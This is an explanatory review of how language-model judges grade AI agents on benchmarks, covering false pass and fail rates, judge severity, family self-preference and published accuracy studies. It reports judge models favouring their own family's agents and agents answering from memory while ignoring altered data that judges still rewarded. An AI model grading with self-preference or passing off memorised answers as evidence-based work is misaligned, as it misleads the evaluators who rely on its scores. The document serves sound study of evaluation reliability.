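# Language models as judges of agentic tasks: family bias, judge capability and reliability

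## How language models grade the work of agents

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools. It can run commands, open files, search the web or fill in a form, then read the result and decide what to do next. An agentic task is a job that takes many of these steps, such as fixing a bug in a program, answering a question from a large workbook or changing a customer's flight. To compare agents, evaluators give each one the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report how many attempts succeed. On many benchmarks, a second language model grades each attempt. Researchers call this model a judge and the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model).

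### When a program cannot check the work

An agent's attempt at a task produces a record and a result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the record a transcript or trajectory. It contains every message, tool call and tool output. The result is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the result is whether a reservation exists in the database. A short program can check a result this definite. Coding benchmarks, for example, run a test suite on the agent's changes. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, describes a benchmark of 657 office workflows in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and similar products. Programs grade the workflows by inspecting the final state of those applications, without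 using a judge.

Programs grade poorly when good work can take many forms. Whether a market study is comprehensive or well sourced depends on what the client needs it for, and experts may disagree. A simple check can fail even on a question about a single file. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) point out in *GDP.xlsx*, a spreadsheet benchmark from the company Surge AI, that a professional's answer about a workbook has no single correct wording. Whether a colleague could accept it depends on many conditions, including some about what the answer must leave out.

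A fixed check can also reject valid work that its author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a customer-service test. The model failed the task as written, although Anthropic says its solution served the customer better. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had a simpler version of this problem. An agent could fail through no fault of its own if the tests looked for a script at a location that the instructions never mentioned.

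*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes assessment by human experts as the most thorough method, but also as costly, hard to scale and prone to inconsistency. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, are cheap and consistent but miss most of the meaning. A model judge can read freely worded work and apply written criteria to it faster than a person can.

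According to Anthropic, a model judge's verdicts can change from run to run, and model judges cost more than programmatic checks and need calibration against human graders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. The document places agentic evaluations outside its scope but adds that its practices apply to many of them.

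### The design of a judge

In its simplest form a judge is a function. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the work under evaluation, C is the context that the evaluator supplies (instructions, criteria, perhaps a model answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Designing a judge means deciding what goes into x and C, what form ŷ takes, and whether J may look for anything beyond what it receives.

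In the narrowest setup, the only part of the agent's work that the judge sees is the final output. The rubric checks in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of multi-week business projects, work this way. The judge receives the task instructions, one criterion and the files the agent submitted, but not the source files those files cite. It is therefore instructed not to fail an item merely because it cannot open a cited source, so a specific, well-formed citation can pass even if the source does not support the claim.

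A judge that also reads the trajectory can compare what the agent reported with what it did. But the trajectory is only a text record, and You et al. note that it may leave out workspace files, database records, the state of the screen and the results of running code. A log that looks complete may not match the files on disk. The judge may also need evidence from outside the environment. To grade a medical report, for example, it may need current prescribing information that is in neither the report nor its training data. A judge confined to x and C then has to rely on its prior assumptions. An evaluator can supply the missing evidence about the environment by letting the judge inspect it as the agent left it.

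The context C normally contains a standard to compare the work against. The most definite standard is a reference answer. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions that models answer without tools, the judge only has to decide whether the model's answer matches the reference. Agentic work more often needs a rubric, a list of criteria that the work should meet.

A judge can also grade an agent's work by comparing it with a rival's. GDPval is a benchmark of workplace documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it uses human experts as graders. An expert sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them. Artificial Analysis runs a version in which a language model replaces the expert and both submissions come from models. It converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings,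 the system used to rank chess players. These ratings rank the agents but do not show that even the best submission was fit to use.

Gu and colleagues list several kinds of verdict: scores on a scale (1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 are all in use), yes-or-no answers, preferences between two candidates and, more rarely, choices from a list. A preference may allow a tie, and some designs distinguish ties between two good candidates from ties between two bad ones. The evaluator then needs a rule for turning verdicts into a score, and a stricter or looser rule would give a different score from the same verdicts. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, gives zero to attempts that fail any blocking check and a weighted score to the rest. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax work counts an attempt as passed if it meets at least 95% of the rubric.

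The remaining choice is whether the judge has tools. You et al. call a judge without tools passive. An agentic judge gathers evidence before it decides. It chooses each check, such as opening a file, querying a database or running code, based on what it has found so far. It adds each result to its findings and, when it stops, derives its verdict from them. Asking several models for the same overall score and counting votes is not agentic judging, because it adds no new evidence.

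*WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, uses a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The judge starts each case with no context from earlier ones. Over several turns, it opens each deliverable, views rendered images one at a time and investigates suspicious passages in the trajectory. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests the judges themselves on how well they acquire evidence, inspect the environment and audit trajectories. Tools let a judge see more, but You and colleagues found uneven gains in accuracy.

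Evaluators may also divide the grading among several judges, called a judge panel. For the rubric checks in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and says it does so to reduce bias towards a judge's own model or family. Each check is always graded by the same single judge. Other Artificial Analysis benchmarks use a majority vote of three judges.

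### One grading run from start to finish

GDP.xlsx makes most of these choices in a fairly strict form. Professionals from 13 fields wrote its 70 requests. Each request comes with one workbook or CSV file (a plain-text table) and a rubric of 3 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. One public task uses a clinical data dictionary, which explains the codes on a set of patient forms. The agent must find the codes, with their values, that identify patients who have not left home in over four weeks or who have arthritis.

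The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment that holds the file, a terminal, a file editor and spreadsheet tools. It can connect only to its own model provider, so the evidence has to come from the file. It has up to 60 minutes and 200 turns. Its first message with text and no tool call ends the attempt and becomes the response. Garre and colleagues grade only this response and ignore any file the agent created, because they want to test whether it understood the workbook, not whether it can produce a new one. In the attempt they analyse, OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra listed three codes for housebound patients along with the arthritis fields, and all the items were real and had the right values.

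Now the judge starts up in the same container. It runs on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and receives the request, the name of the input file and all the criteria in one session. It reads the response and may open the file or run code to verify a claim. It may not complete the task itself, nor give credit for anything that the response does not contain. For each criterion it must write out its reasoning before it gives the verdict, and it must tie every failing verdict to the part of the response at fault. The rubric for this task has seven criteria, abridged here:

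| | The response should state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only correct housebound codes | met |
| 2 | all eight housebound codes | not met |
| 3 | the correct value for all housebound codes | not met |
| 4 | that the baseline form has no arthritis field | not met |
| 5 | only correct arthritis fields | met |
| 6 | all the arthritis fields | met |
| 7 | the arthritis value for both fields | met |

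The response fails criterion 2 because it omits five of the eight housebound codes. It fails criterion 3 for the same reason, since that criterion requires the correct values for all eight codes and the response gives only three. Criterion 4 tests whether the agent noticed that part of what the user wanted does not exist on one of the forms, which the response never mentions.

The benchmark records each verdict as 1 or 0 and averages them, which gives this attempt a reward of 4/7, or about 0.57. An attempt passes only if its reward is exactly 1, so this one fails. A model normally makes five attempts at each task. Garre and colleagues calculate the share of attempts that pass on each task, then average those shares over all 70 tasks to get the model's headline score. They exclude attempts that time out or end in a provider error, but count an attempt that runs through its 200 turns as an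 empty response.

The way empty responses are graded helps explain the strict rule. By the paper's count, an empty response satisfies 263 of the 791 criteria, about a third, because these criteria only forbid a named error or apply only if the response mentions a certain item. An agent could therefore earn partial credit for submitting nothing. It could not pass, because every rubric also has at least one criterion that requires a stated fact or a full list. At the launch in September 2026, the best of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

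The same judge model grades every attempt with the same instructions. Garre and colleagues name the judge's software but not its model, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the judge shares a developer with any of the models under test, which include models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Wrong verdicts and the two concerns

The terms below help describe exactly how a judge goes wrong. The examples are hypothetical and use the data-dictionary task where possible.

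- *Reference label*: the verdict that evaluators treat as correct when they check a judge, which they take from human experts or from the state of the environment. An expert opens the dictionary, counts eight housebound codes and marks an answer with three as a fail.
- *False pass*: the judge passes an attempt that truly failed. It reads a tidy list of three codes, assumes that the list is complete and finds nothing else to object to. The false pass rate, f, is the share of truly failed attempts that the judge passes.
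- *False fail*: the judge fails an attempt that truly succeeded. The answer gives all eight codes in an unusual layout, and the judge overlooks two of them. The false fail rate, m, is the share of truly successful attempts that the judge fails.
- *Severity*: a judge's general tendency to score low, whoever did the work. One judge gives most reports 5 out of 10 where another gives the same reports 7. The opposite tendency is leniency.
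- *Model family*: the models of one developer or one model line. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 belong to the same family, and GPT 6 Astra belongs to another.

A judge may favour agents built on models from its own family. The usual example is a Claude model that grades agents built on Anthropic's models alongside agents built on competitors' models. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge scores its own model's output higher than the quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for related models. The judge would have a higher f or a lower m for these agents than for others whose work is equally good. Family preference can move one developer's agents up the ranking, whereas leniency raises every agent's score. A high score for an agent built on a related model does not establish the bias by itself, since that agent may have done better work.

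The other concern is that a weaker judge may pass work that a stronger one would fail. To notice that five codes are missing, a judge has to work out that there should be eight, which may take nearly as much skill as the task itself. A judge without that skill sees three correct codes and no mistake. If this happens often, f and the measured pass rate rise, so the tasks' apparent difficulty (one minus the measured pass rate) falls although the agents have not improved. A weak judge could also fail correct work that it does not follow, which would raise m and make the tasks look harder. The concern therefore assumes that f grows more than m as judges get weaker.

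## How grading errors change a benchmark score

Suppose that an agent truly succeeds on a share p of its attempts. A benchmark cannot report p directly. It reports q, the share of attempts that the judge passed, and q has two parts. The judge passes a share 1 − m of the true successes, which contributes p(1 − m). It also passes a share f of the true failures, which contributes (1 − p)f. Together:

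q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. The same equation links the share of people who test positive in a medical screening to the share who have the disease. Rogan and Gladen solved it for the true share in 1978, and an evaluator who knows m and f can correct a judge's score in the same way. Papers that take this approach usually call 1 − m the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity.

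### When a score comes out too high

Subtracting p from both sides gives the distortion:

q − p = f − (f + m)p

If every attempt truly fails (p = 0), the score is too high by f. The error falls linearly as p rises, and at p = 1 the score is too low by m. The judge therefore inflates the score when p is below f/(f + m), and it inflates the hardest tasks most. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with f = 0.30 and m = 0.10, which overstates true success rates below 0.75 and understates those above it.

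The table applies the formula to three hypothetical judges. The columns on the right show the measured pass rate for agents whose true rates are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90.

| Judge | m | f | Inflates below | p = 0.10 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.365 | 0.495 | 0.885 |
| Severe | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.115 | 0.245 | 0.635 |

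In 100 attempts by the agent with p = 0.30, the lenient judge passes an average of 28.5 of the 30 successes and 21 of the 70 failures. This gives a score of 0.495, and about two in five of the passes are wrong. The severe judge, with the two error rates swapped, gives a score of 0.245, which makes the tasks look harder than they are.

Errors can also cancel. With m = 0.35 and f = 0.15, a judge would give this agent the correct score of 0.30 while getting 21% of verdicts wrong, so a correct average is weak evidence that a judge's individual verdicts are accurate.

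False passes inflate a benchmark score most when almost no runs succeed. On the coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), four of the models earn full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. If the accurate judge in the table decided pass or fail for such runs, it would report a pass rate of 5.9% where the true rate is 1.0% and 8.4% where it is 3.8%, and most of the passes would be false. The benchmark itself gives partial credit, and a model judge grades only 0.85% of the total weight because of concerns about bias and reliability.

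### Comparing two agents

Benchmarks mostly serve to compare agents, and a comparison can survive errors that ruin the individual scores. If the judge has the same m and f for agents A and B, subtracting one score from the other removes the constant f:

q_A − q_B = (p_A − p_B)(1 − m − f)

The measured gap between A and B is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f, so A stays ahead as long as m + f is below 1. A judge that passes attempts at random has m + f = 1, and the measured gap is zero. If m + f is above 1, the order reverses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, identify the factor as Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing.

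The lenient judge multiplies the gap between two agents' true success rates by 0.65. It scores agents with true rates of 0.30 and 0.40 at 0.495 and 0.56, so a lead of 10 points becomes 6.5. Chance variation between attempts does not shrink with the gap, so an evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many attempts to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence.

The factor also affects the choice of judge. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked a set of responses for safety violations, which were present in 8.3% of them. The first judge agreed with the reference labels 90% of the time and the second 85%, but the first found only 57% of the violations, while the second found 76%. Their factors were 0.49 and 0.61, so the less accurate judge would preserve more of a real difference between models. When one outcome is rare, a judge can agree with the labels most of the time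 by seldom reporting it.

All this assumes equal error rates for all agents, and family preference violates that assumption. Suppose two agents both have p = 0.30 and m = 0.05, but the judge has a false pass rate of 0.15 for the agent from its own family and 0.05 for the other. The reported scores are then 0.39 and 0.32, a seven-point lead for the first agent even though their true rates are equal. The second agent would need a true rate of about 0.38 to get the same reported score as the first.

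More generally, when two agents are equally good, the false lead is

(1 − p)(f_A − f_B) − p(m_A − m_B)

A preference that causes false passes distorts scores most on hard tasks, because there are more failures that the judge can wrongly pass. At p = 0.90, the same preference would create a lead of only one point.

Small differences in the false pass rate, f, can matter when the leading models have similar scores. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday assistant tasks and used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to judge 90 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge's own model, passed 61.4%. If about 38% of attempts truly fail, a false pass rate three percentage points higher for OpenAI's models would add about one point to their scores, which is nearly the gap between first and third place.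 Readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether such a difference in f exists.

Error rates can also differ for reasons other than favouritism. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points ahead, but the two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. Gemma 4 therefore reversed the ranking against a model of its own family. The study tested exam answers, but grading errors affect scores on agentic tasks in the same way.

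Comparing two agents' scores can still mislead when 1 − m − f is the same for both. Suppose a judge has m = 0.05 and f = 0.15 for one agent, and m = 0.15 and f = 0.05 for another. Although 1 − m − f is 0.80 for both, the judge would score them at 0.39 and 0.29 if p = 0.30 for each. An evaluator therefore has to compare m and f separately across agents.

### All-or-nothing rubrics

The formula treats each attempt as one verdict. But *ShellBench*, like GDP.xlsx, passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion, so an error on one criterion can change the verdict on the whole attempt.

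If a judge has a false fail rate of a on each of k criteria and its errors are independent, a perfect attempt passes with probability (1 − a)^k. With 20 criteria and a 2% false fail rate, that is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so the judge would fail about a third of all perfect attempts. At the same rate, the chance of passing would be 90% for the shortest rubric in ShellBench (five criteria), 77% for the longest (thirteen), and 55% for a 30-criterion rubric, the maximum in GDP.xlsx.

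False passes become rarer under the same rule. Let b be the false pass rate on a single criterion. An attempt that truly misses j criteria passes only if the judge overlooks every miss and makes no mistake on the other criteria, which has probability b^j(1 − a)^(k − j). With b = 0.30 and the other numbers as before, an attempt with one miss passes 20% of the time, one with two misses 6% and one with three misses 2%. Long all-or-nothing rubrics raise m and lower f, which makes the tasks look harder, unless the agents produce many near misses.

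Near misses can be common. One ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant that suits all the dinner guests and to name the files that support the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the required sources. For attempts like these, one or two oversights by the judge would be enough for a false pass. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes such an oversight. A criterion required all the information in a research report to fall within 2019–2023, but the judge accepted the report's stated period and missed older evidence in the text.

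This can distort comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents each succeed on 30% of attempts, but one misses a single criterion whenever it fails and the other misses three. With the 20-criterion rubric and the same values of a and b, their measured pass rates are 0.34 and 0.21. The judge treats each criterion the same way for both agents, yet its false pass rate for whole attempts is ten times higher for the first. An evaluator who saw only the pass rates could mistake the difference for favouritism.

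Partial credit is less sensitive to single grading errors than all-or-nothing scoring. A 2% false fail rate lowers a perfect attempt's partial-credit score by an average of two points, but lowers its chance of passing by 33 points. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of personal errands on a simulated computer, reports both a weighted rubric score and a stricter perfect rate, the share of tasks on which the agent meets every criterion.

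An error rate for single criteria therefore cannot be used as m or f in the pass-rate formula. Koc and colleagues compared their judge with human graders one criterion at a time, and state that this does not establish its accuracy on whole tasks. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents in live use, reports a similar mismatch in its own correction. The correction required a detection rate for single turns of a conversation, but the available rate was for patterns of faults, so the paper treats the corrected figure as a rough order of magnitude.

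### Severity and difficulty in the many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have a similar problem with human examiners, since a candidate's mark depends on the candidate, the question and the person who marks it. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) credits to Linacre (1989), gives each of these a number on a common scale. For an agent that a judge passes or fails on a task, it takes the form

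log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − severity

Success here means that the judge passes the attempt. The log-odds of success, measured in logits, are the natural logarithm of the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. An agent with a 30% chance of passing has log-odds of about −0.85. A judge one logit more lenient would raise that chance to 54%, and a judge one logit more severe would lower it to 14%.

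With only one judge, severity is the same in every observation and appears only in the sum difficulty + severity. Adding one logit to the difficulty of every task and subtracting one from the judge's severity therefore leaves the model's predictions unchanged. This means that lenient grading of hard tasks looks identical to neutral grading of easier ones. More attempts, agents or tasks would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they could not separate difficulty from severity.

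When two judges grade the same attempts, their grades show which judge is more severe and by how much. Both may still be lenient, so measuring either judge's absolute severity requires an outside standard. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate how hateful social media comments were. They held the comments' scores and the difficulty of the survey questions at values estimated from human ratings, so any general shift in a model's ratings appeared as its severity relative to people. Their version of the statistical model has an extra term for each step of a rating scale, as does the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits to ratings of summaries.

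*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found large differences in severity among twelve models that scored the same 977 student essays from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's, although all twelve had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlations can be similar despite such a gap because they do not change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay. The order of the judges and the 219-point spread stayed the same when Sunkavalli measured severity from the judges' own average instead of the human scores, so the human scores were needed only for claims about severity relative to people.

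When scores are converted to pass or fail, a severe judge fails some work that should pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays in the sample passed by the human score but were failed by one of the severe judges. False passes made up 1%.

The basic model gives each judge a single severity that applies to all agents, so it cannot represent family preference. An evaluator can add a term for each pair of judge and agent, but with only one judge, that term cannot be separated from the agent's ability, just as severity cannot be separated from task difficulty.

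### Where the assumptions fail

The pass-rate formula always holds when m and f are the judge's actual error rates on the attempts being scored, because it only counts those errors. It can give a wrong pass rate when an evaluator takes m and f from other tasks or agents. Lee and colleagues allow the true pass rate to differ between the two sets, but assume that the judge's errors depend only on whether the work is correct. Collot and colleagues make a similar assumption across models and name family preference as a case that violates it.

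Task difficulty can violate it too. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, note that a judge's reliability usually varies, and they estimate separate error rates for different groups of responses. Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with p = 0.50 and f = 0.05, and half are hard, with p = 0.10 and f = 0.30, while m is 0.05 throughout. The overall true rate is 0.30. The simple average of the two false pass rates, 0.175, would predict a score of about 0.41, but the judge would report 0.43 because most of the failures are on the hard tasks, where it is more lenient. The true gap of 40 points between the easy and hard halves would shrink to 13.5 points in the judge's scores.

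Severity may also vary with the quality of the work, in which case a single number cannot describe it. Sunkavalli sorted a second collection of essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges with another rater. On two of the four essay sets, every judge became more severe as quality rose. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

The all-or-nothing calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a judge may carry a good or bad impression of an attempt from one criterion to the next, which researchers who study examiners call a halo effect. If false fails on all 20 criteria in the earlier example always occurred together, a perfect attempt would pass 98% of the time instead of 67%. Shared errors also make false passes more likely. An attempt that misses two criteria would pass up to 30% of the time instead of 6%. In Sunkavalli's test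 on six cheaper judges, grading each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect.

If the judge misreads a criterion the same way every time, neither separate calls nor more attempts at the same task will average out the error. Each task in *ShellBench* has at least 500 attempts, and one such misreading could affect them all.

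## How accurate model judges are on agentic tasks

Researchers distinguish reliability, which is how often a judge agrees with itself on a second run or with other judges, from validity, which is how often it agrees with the reference label. Reliability is easier to measure because the evaluator only has to run the judges again, while measuring validity requires expert labels or a program that can inspect the environment. But high reliability does not show that f and m are low, because a judge can misread a criterion the same way every time, and two judges can make the same mistakes.

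### Agreement with labels and between judges

Even agreement with the reference labels can mislead when most attempts fail. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed, a judge that fails everything agrees with the labels 95% of the time, and so does a judge that passes all five successes and five of the failures. Cohen's kappa tells them apart by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

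Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two graders would reach if each assigned passes at random at its usual rate. Kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second, and would be 1 for a perfect judge.

Kappa still depends on the share of attempts that succeed. A judge with the same error rates on two benchmarks, f = 0.15 and m = 0.04, would have a kappa of 0.81 on the one where half the attempts succeed and 0.35 on the one where 5% do. This makes kappas from benchmarks of different difficulty hard to compare, so f and m are more useful when a study lets us calculate them.

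Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, show how widely reliability and validity can differ. They gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record the activity of genes in individual cells. For each question, they also altered the data files to support a different answer. For example, they swapped the values of two genes in every cell, so that a different gene marked the endothelial cells. Agents built on Claude models followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The agents could often give the original answer from memory, since they answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data.

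A judge built on Claude Opus 5.5 then graded the runs. Zhang and Li gave it the question, the benchmark's original answer, a condensed record of the analysis and the agent's final answer, but did not tell it that the data might have changed. A second judge, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, graded some of the same runs. The two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.91, and their verdicts on whether the answer was correct had a kappa of 1.00.

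Yet both judges usually rewarded agents for ignoring the data. When Zhang and Li compared pairs of runs, one that followed the reversed data and one that did not, the Claude judge gave the first run the higher score 12% of the time, and the GPT judge did so 10% of the time. An evaluator that rewarded use of the data would do so close to 100% of the time. The benchmark's own score, which compares the answer with the original key, was higher for the first run 11% of the time.

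Reversing the data changed the benchmark score by an average of 0.67 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the Claude judge's score by 0.42. Both scores tended to fall when an agent followed the new evidence, so the smaller change in the judge's score does not show that it is a better or worse evaluator.

These judges were accurate about whether an answer matched the key, but not about whether the agent had worked from its data. Much of the problem came from their instructions. When Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the reference answer was not enough, the figures rose from 12% and 10% to 83% and 73%.

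### Error rates for single criteria and whole attempts

Some of the lowest error rates come from short criteria with definite answers. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. One task is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, grades one criterion at a time. It receives the request, the agent's output and a log of the changes the agent made, but not the trajectory.

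To check the judge, experts graded the work of three agents on 60 tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts, which gave 747 labels. The judge passed 7 of the 535 criteria that the work failed, so f = 1.3%. It failed 4 of the 212 that the work met, so m = 1.9%. Kappa is 0.96. These rates are rough because they are based on only 11 errors, and the data are compatible with an m of almost 5%.

Vidgen and colleagues also report a 1.2% false positive rate when the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, grades work by the same model. This is one false pass among all 84 criteria, including those the work truly met, so it is not comparable with the 1.3%, which has a different denominator.

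These are error rates for single criteria, but an attempt passes only if it meets them all. On a task with four criteria, which is about the average, the judge would fail 7% of perfect attempts and pass about 1% of attempts that miss one criterion, assuming its errors are independent. An agent with a true success rate of 24% would score about 23%, so the judge's errors would change scores on this benchmark very little.

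The false fail rate also depends on whose work the judge grades. Experts wrote a reference answer for each of the 480 tasks, and the judge passed all of these answers on every criterion. The experts had checked their answers against the rubrics while writing them, so the answers probably fit the criteria more closely than an agent's work does.

Judges make more errors when they give one verdict on a whole attempt. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 agents' attempts at tasks on Android phones. Graduate students labelled 492 as successes and 439 as failures. The researchers tested 30 judges, combining six judging methods with five models, and found accuracies from 76.4% to 90.9%. Chance variation explains little of that range. Across three runs of each model on 100 attempts, the standard deviation was at most four points.

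The published recall (1 − m) and balanced accuracy (the average of 1 − m and 1 − f) give f and m for each of the 30 judges. Across them, f ranges from 6% to 40% and m from 2% to 38%. The most accurate judge used Gemini 3 Flash, as *APEX-Agents* does, but its false pass rate was 15.3%, about twelve times as high as on the single criteria. Knowing only which model a judge uses therefore gives little indication of its accuracy.

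An older study of web agents found even more errors. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, had experts label 1,302 attempts from five web benchmarks and tested 12 judges. The judge with the highest precision used GPT-4o. It failed 16.9% of the true successes, and 30.2% of the attempts it passed had truly failed. This second figure is one minus the precision, and it is not f, because it is a share of the passes and not of the failures. Converting it requires the true success rate, p:

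f = (1 − m) × p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision

For this judge, f would be 9% if a fifth of the attempts succeeded and 24% if two fifths did.

| Study | Judge and what it saw | Unit | f | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, final output and changes | criterion | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, up to 48 screenshots | attempt | 15.3% | 3.7% |
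| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, all screenshots with taps marked | attempt | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, all screenshots with taps marked | attempt | 40.2% | 1.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, last screenshot and screen layout | attempt | 7.3% | 38.1% |
| Lù and colleagues | GPT-4o, actions and final page | attempt | 9–24% if p is 20–40% | 16.9% |

The models in the web study are now well out of date. Wang and colleagues adapted that study's judging method to phone tasks and ran it with Gemini 3 Flash, which gave f = 13.3% and m = 8.3%. Because the tasks differ, this result does not show how much judges have improved on web tasks, but it suggests that newer judges still pass a noticeable share of failed attempts.

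Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because they wanted to select successful attempts for training other models. But precision is a poor guide for ranking agents. Wang and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of 24 agent and benchmark combinations with the human ranking. Judges with higher balanced accuracy came closer to the human ranking (a correlation of 0.87), but precision was uncorrelated with closeness to the human ranking (0.00). GPT-5-mini, given only the last screenshot, had a precision of 90.5%, among the highest of the judges, but marked more than a third of the successful attempts as failures.

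### Comparing judges with people

People also disagree when they grade agents' work. In the phone study, two annotators who labelled the same attempt agreed 88.4% of the time. In the web study, annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on one agent's attempts at one benchmark. The best judge in the phone study matched the labels 90.9% of the time, which could suggest that it grades better than a person.

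However, this comparison understates how accurate the annotators are. The 88.4% is how often two annotators agreed with each other, while the 90.9% is how often the judge agreed with a final label that annotators settled by discussion. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the final label. If the final label is always the same as theirs when they agree, a single annotator differs from it about half as often as two annotators differ from each other. That is about 6% of the time, so a single annotator would match the label on roughly 94% of attempts. This estimate is somewhat generous, since the annotators' own votes helped decide the label. It puts the best judge about three points behind a typical annotator and the worst about 18 points behind.

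Human disagreement also limits how precisely anyone can measure a judge's accuracy. If a few percent of the final labels are wrong, some of the judge's apparent errors are correct verdicts, and an f of 2% measured on those labels would be unreliable. Labels based on the state of a database avoid this problem but depend on the program that checks it. In the web study, the benchmarks' own rule-based checks missed 44% of the attempts that experts considered successful.

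### What the judge can see

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) avoids the need for human labels by adding errors to correct runs. A script first handles refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk. Mohammadi then changes one step, for example so that a refund is issued without the required eligibility check, and replays the run so that later steps stay consistent with the change. This produced 100 correct runs and 300 with a fault.

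When a judge built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it missed 39% of the faults and flagged 33% of the correct runs. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it missed 14% of the faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs, although that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%.

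In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the customer still got the right refund or the right referral to a human, so a fault does not always mean a failed task. The other 125 are closer to failed attempts in the usual sense. The judge that saw only the reply missed 16% of these 125 runs, and the judge that saw every step missed 2%.

The judge that read only the final reply flagged 61% of all faults, but this figure overstates its ability to detect them. Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply exactly as it was in the correct run, so this judge cannot detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts each judge's flag rate on the matching correct runs, which leaves 16 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 83 for the judge that read every step.

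Instructions account for part of this difference. Where the fault did not change the reply, the judge had an advantage of 100 points when it checked each step and 69 points when it had the same view but was asked only about the reply. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, missed just 1% of faults because it flagged nearly everything, including all 100 correct runs.

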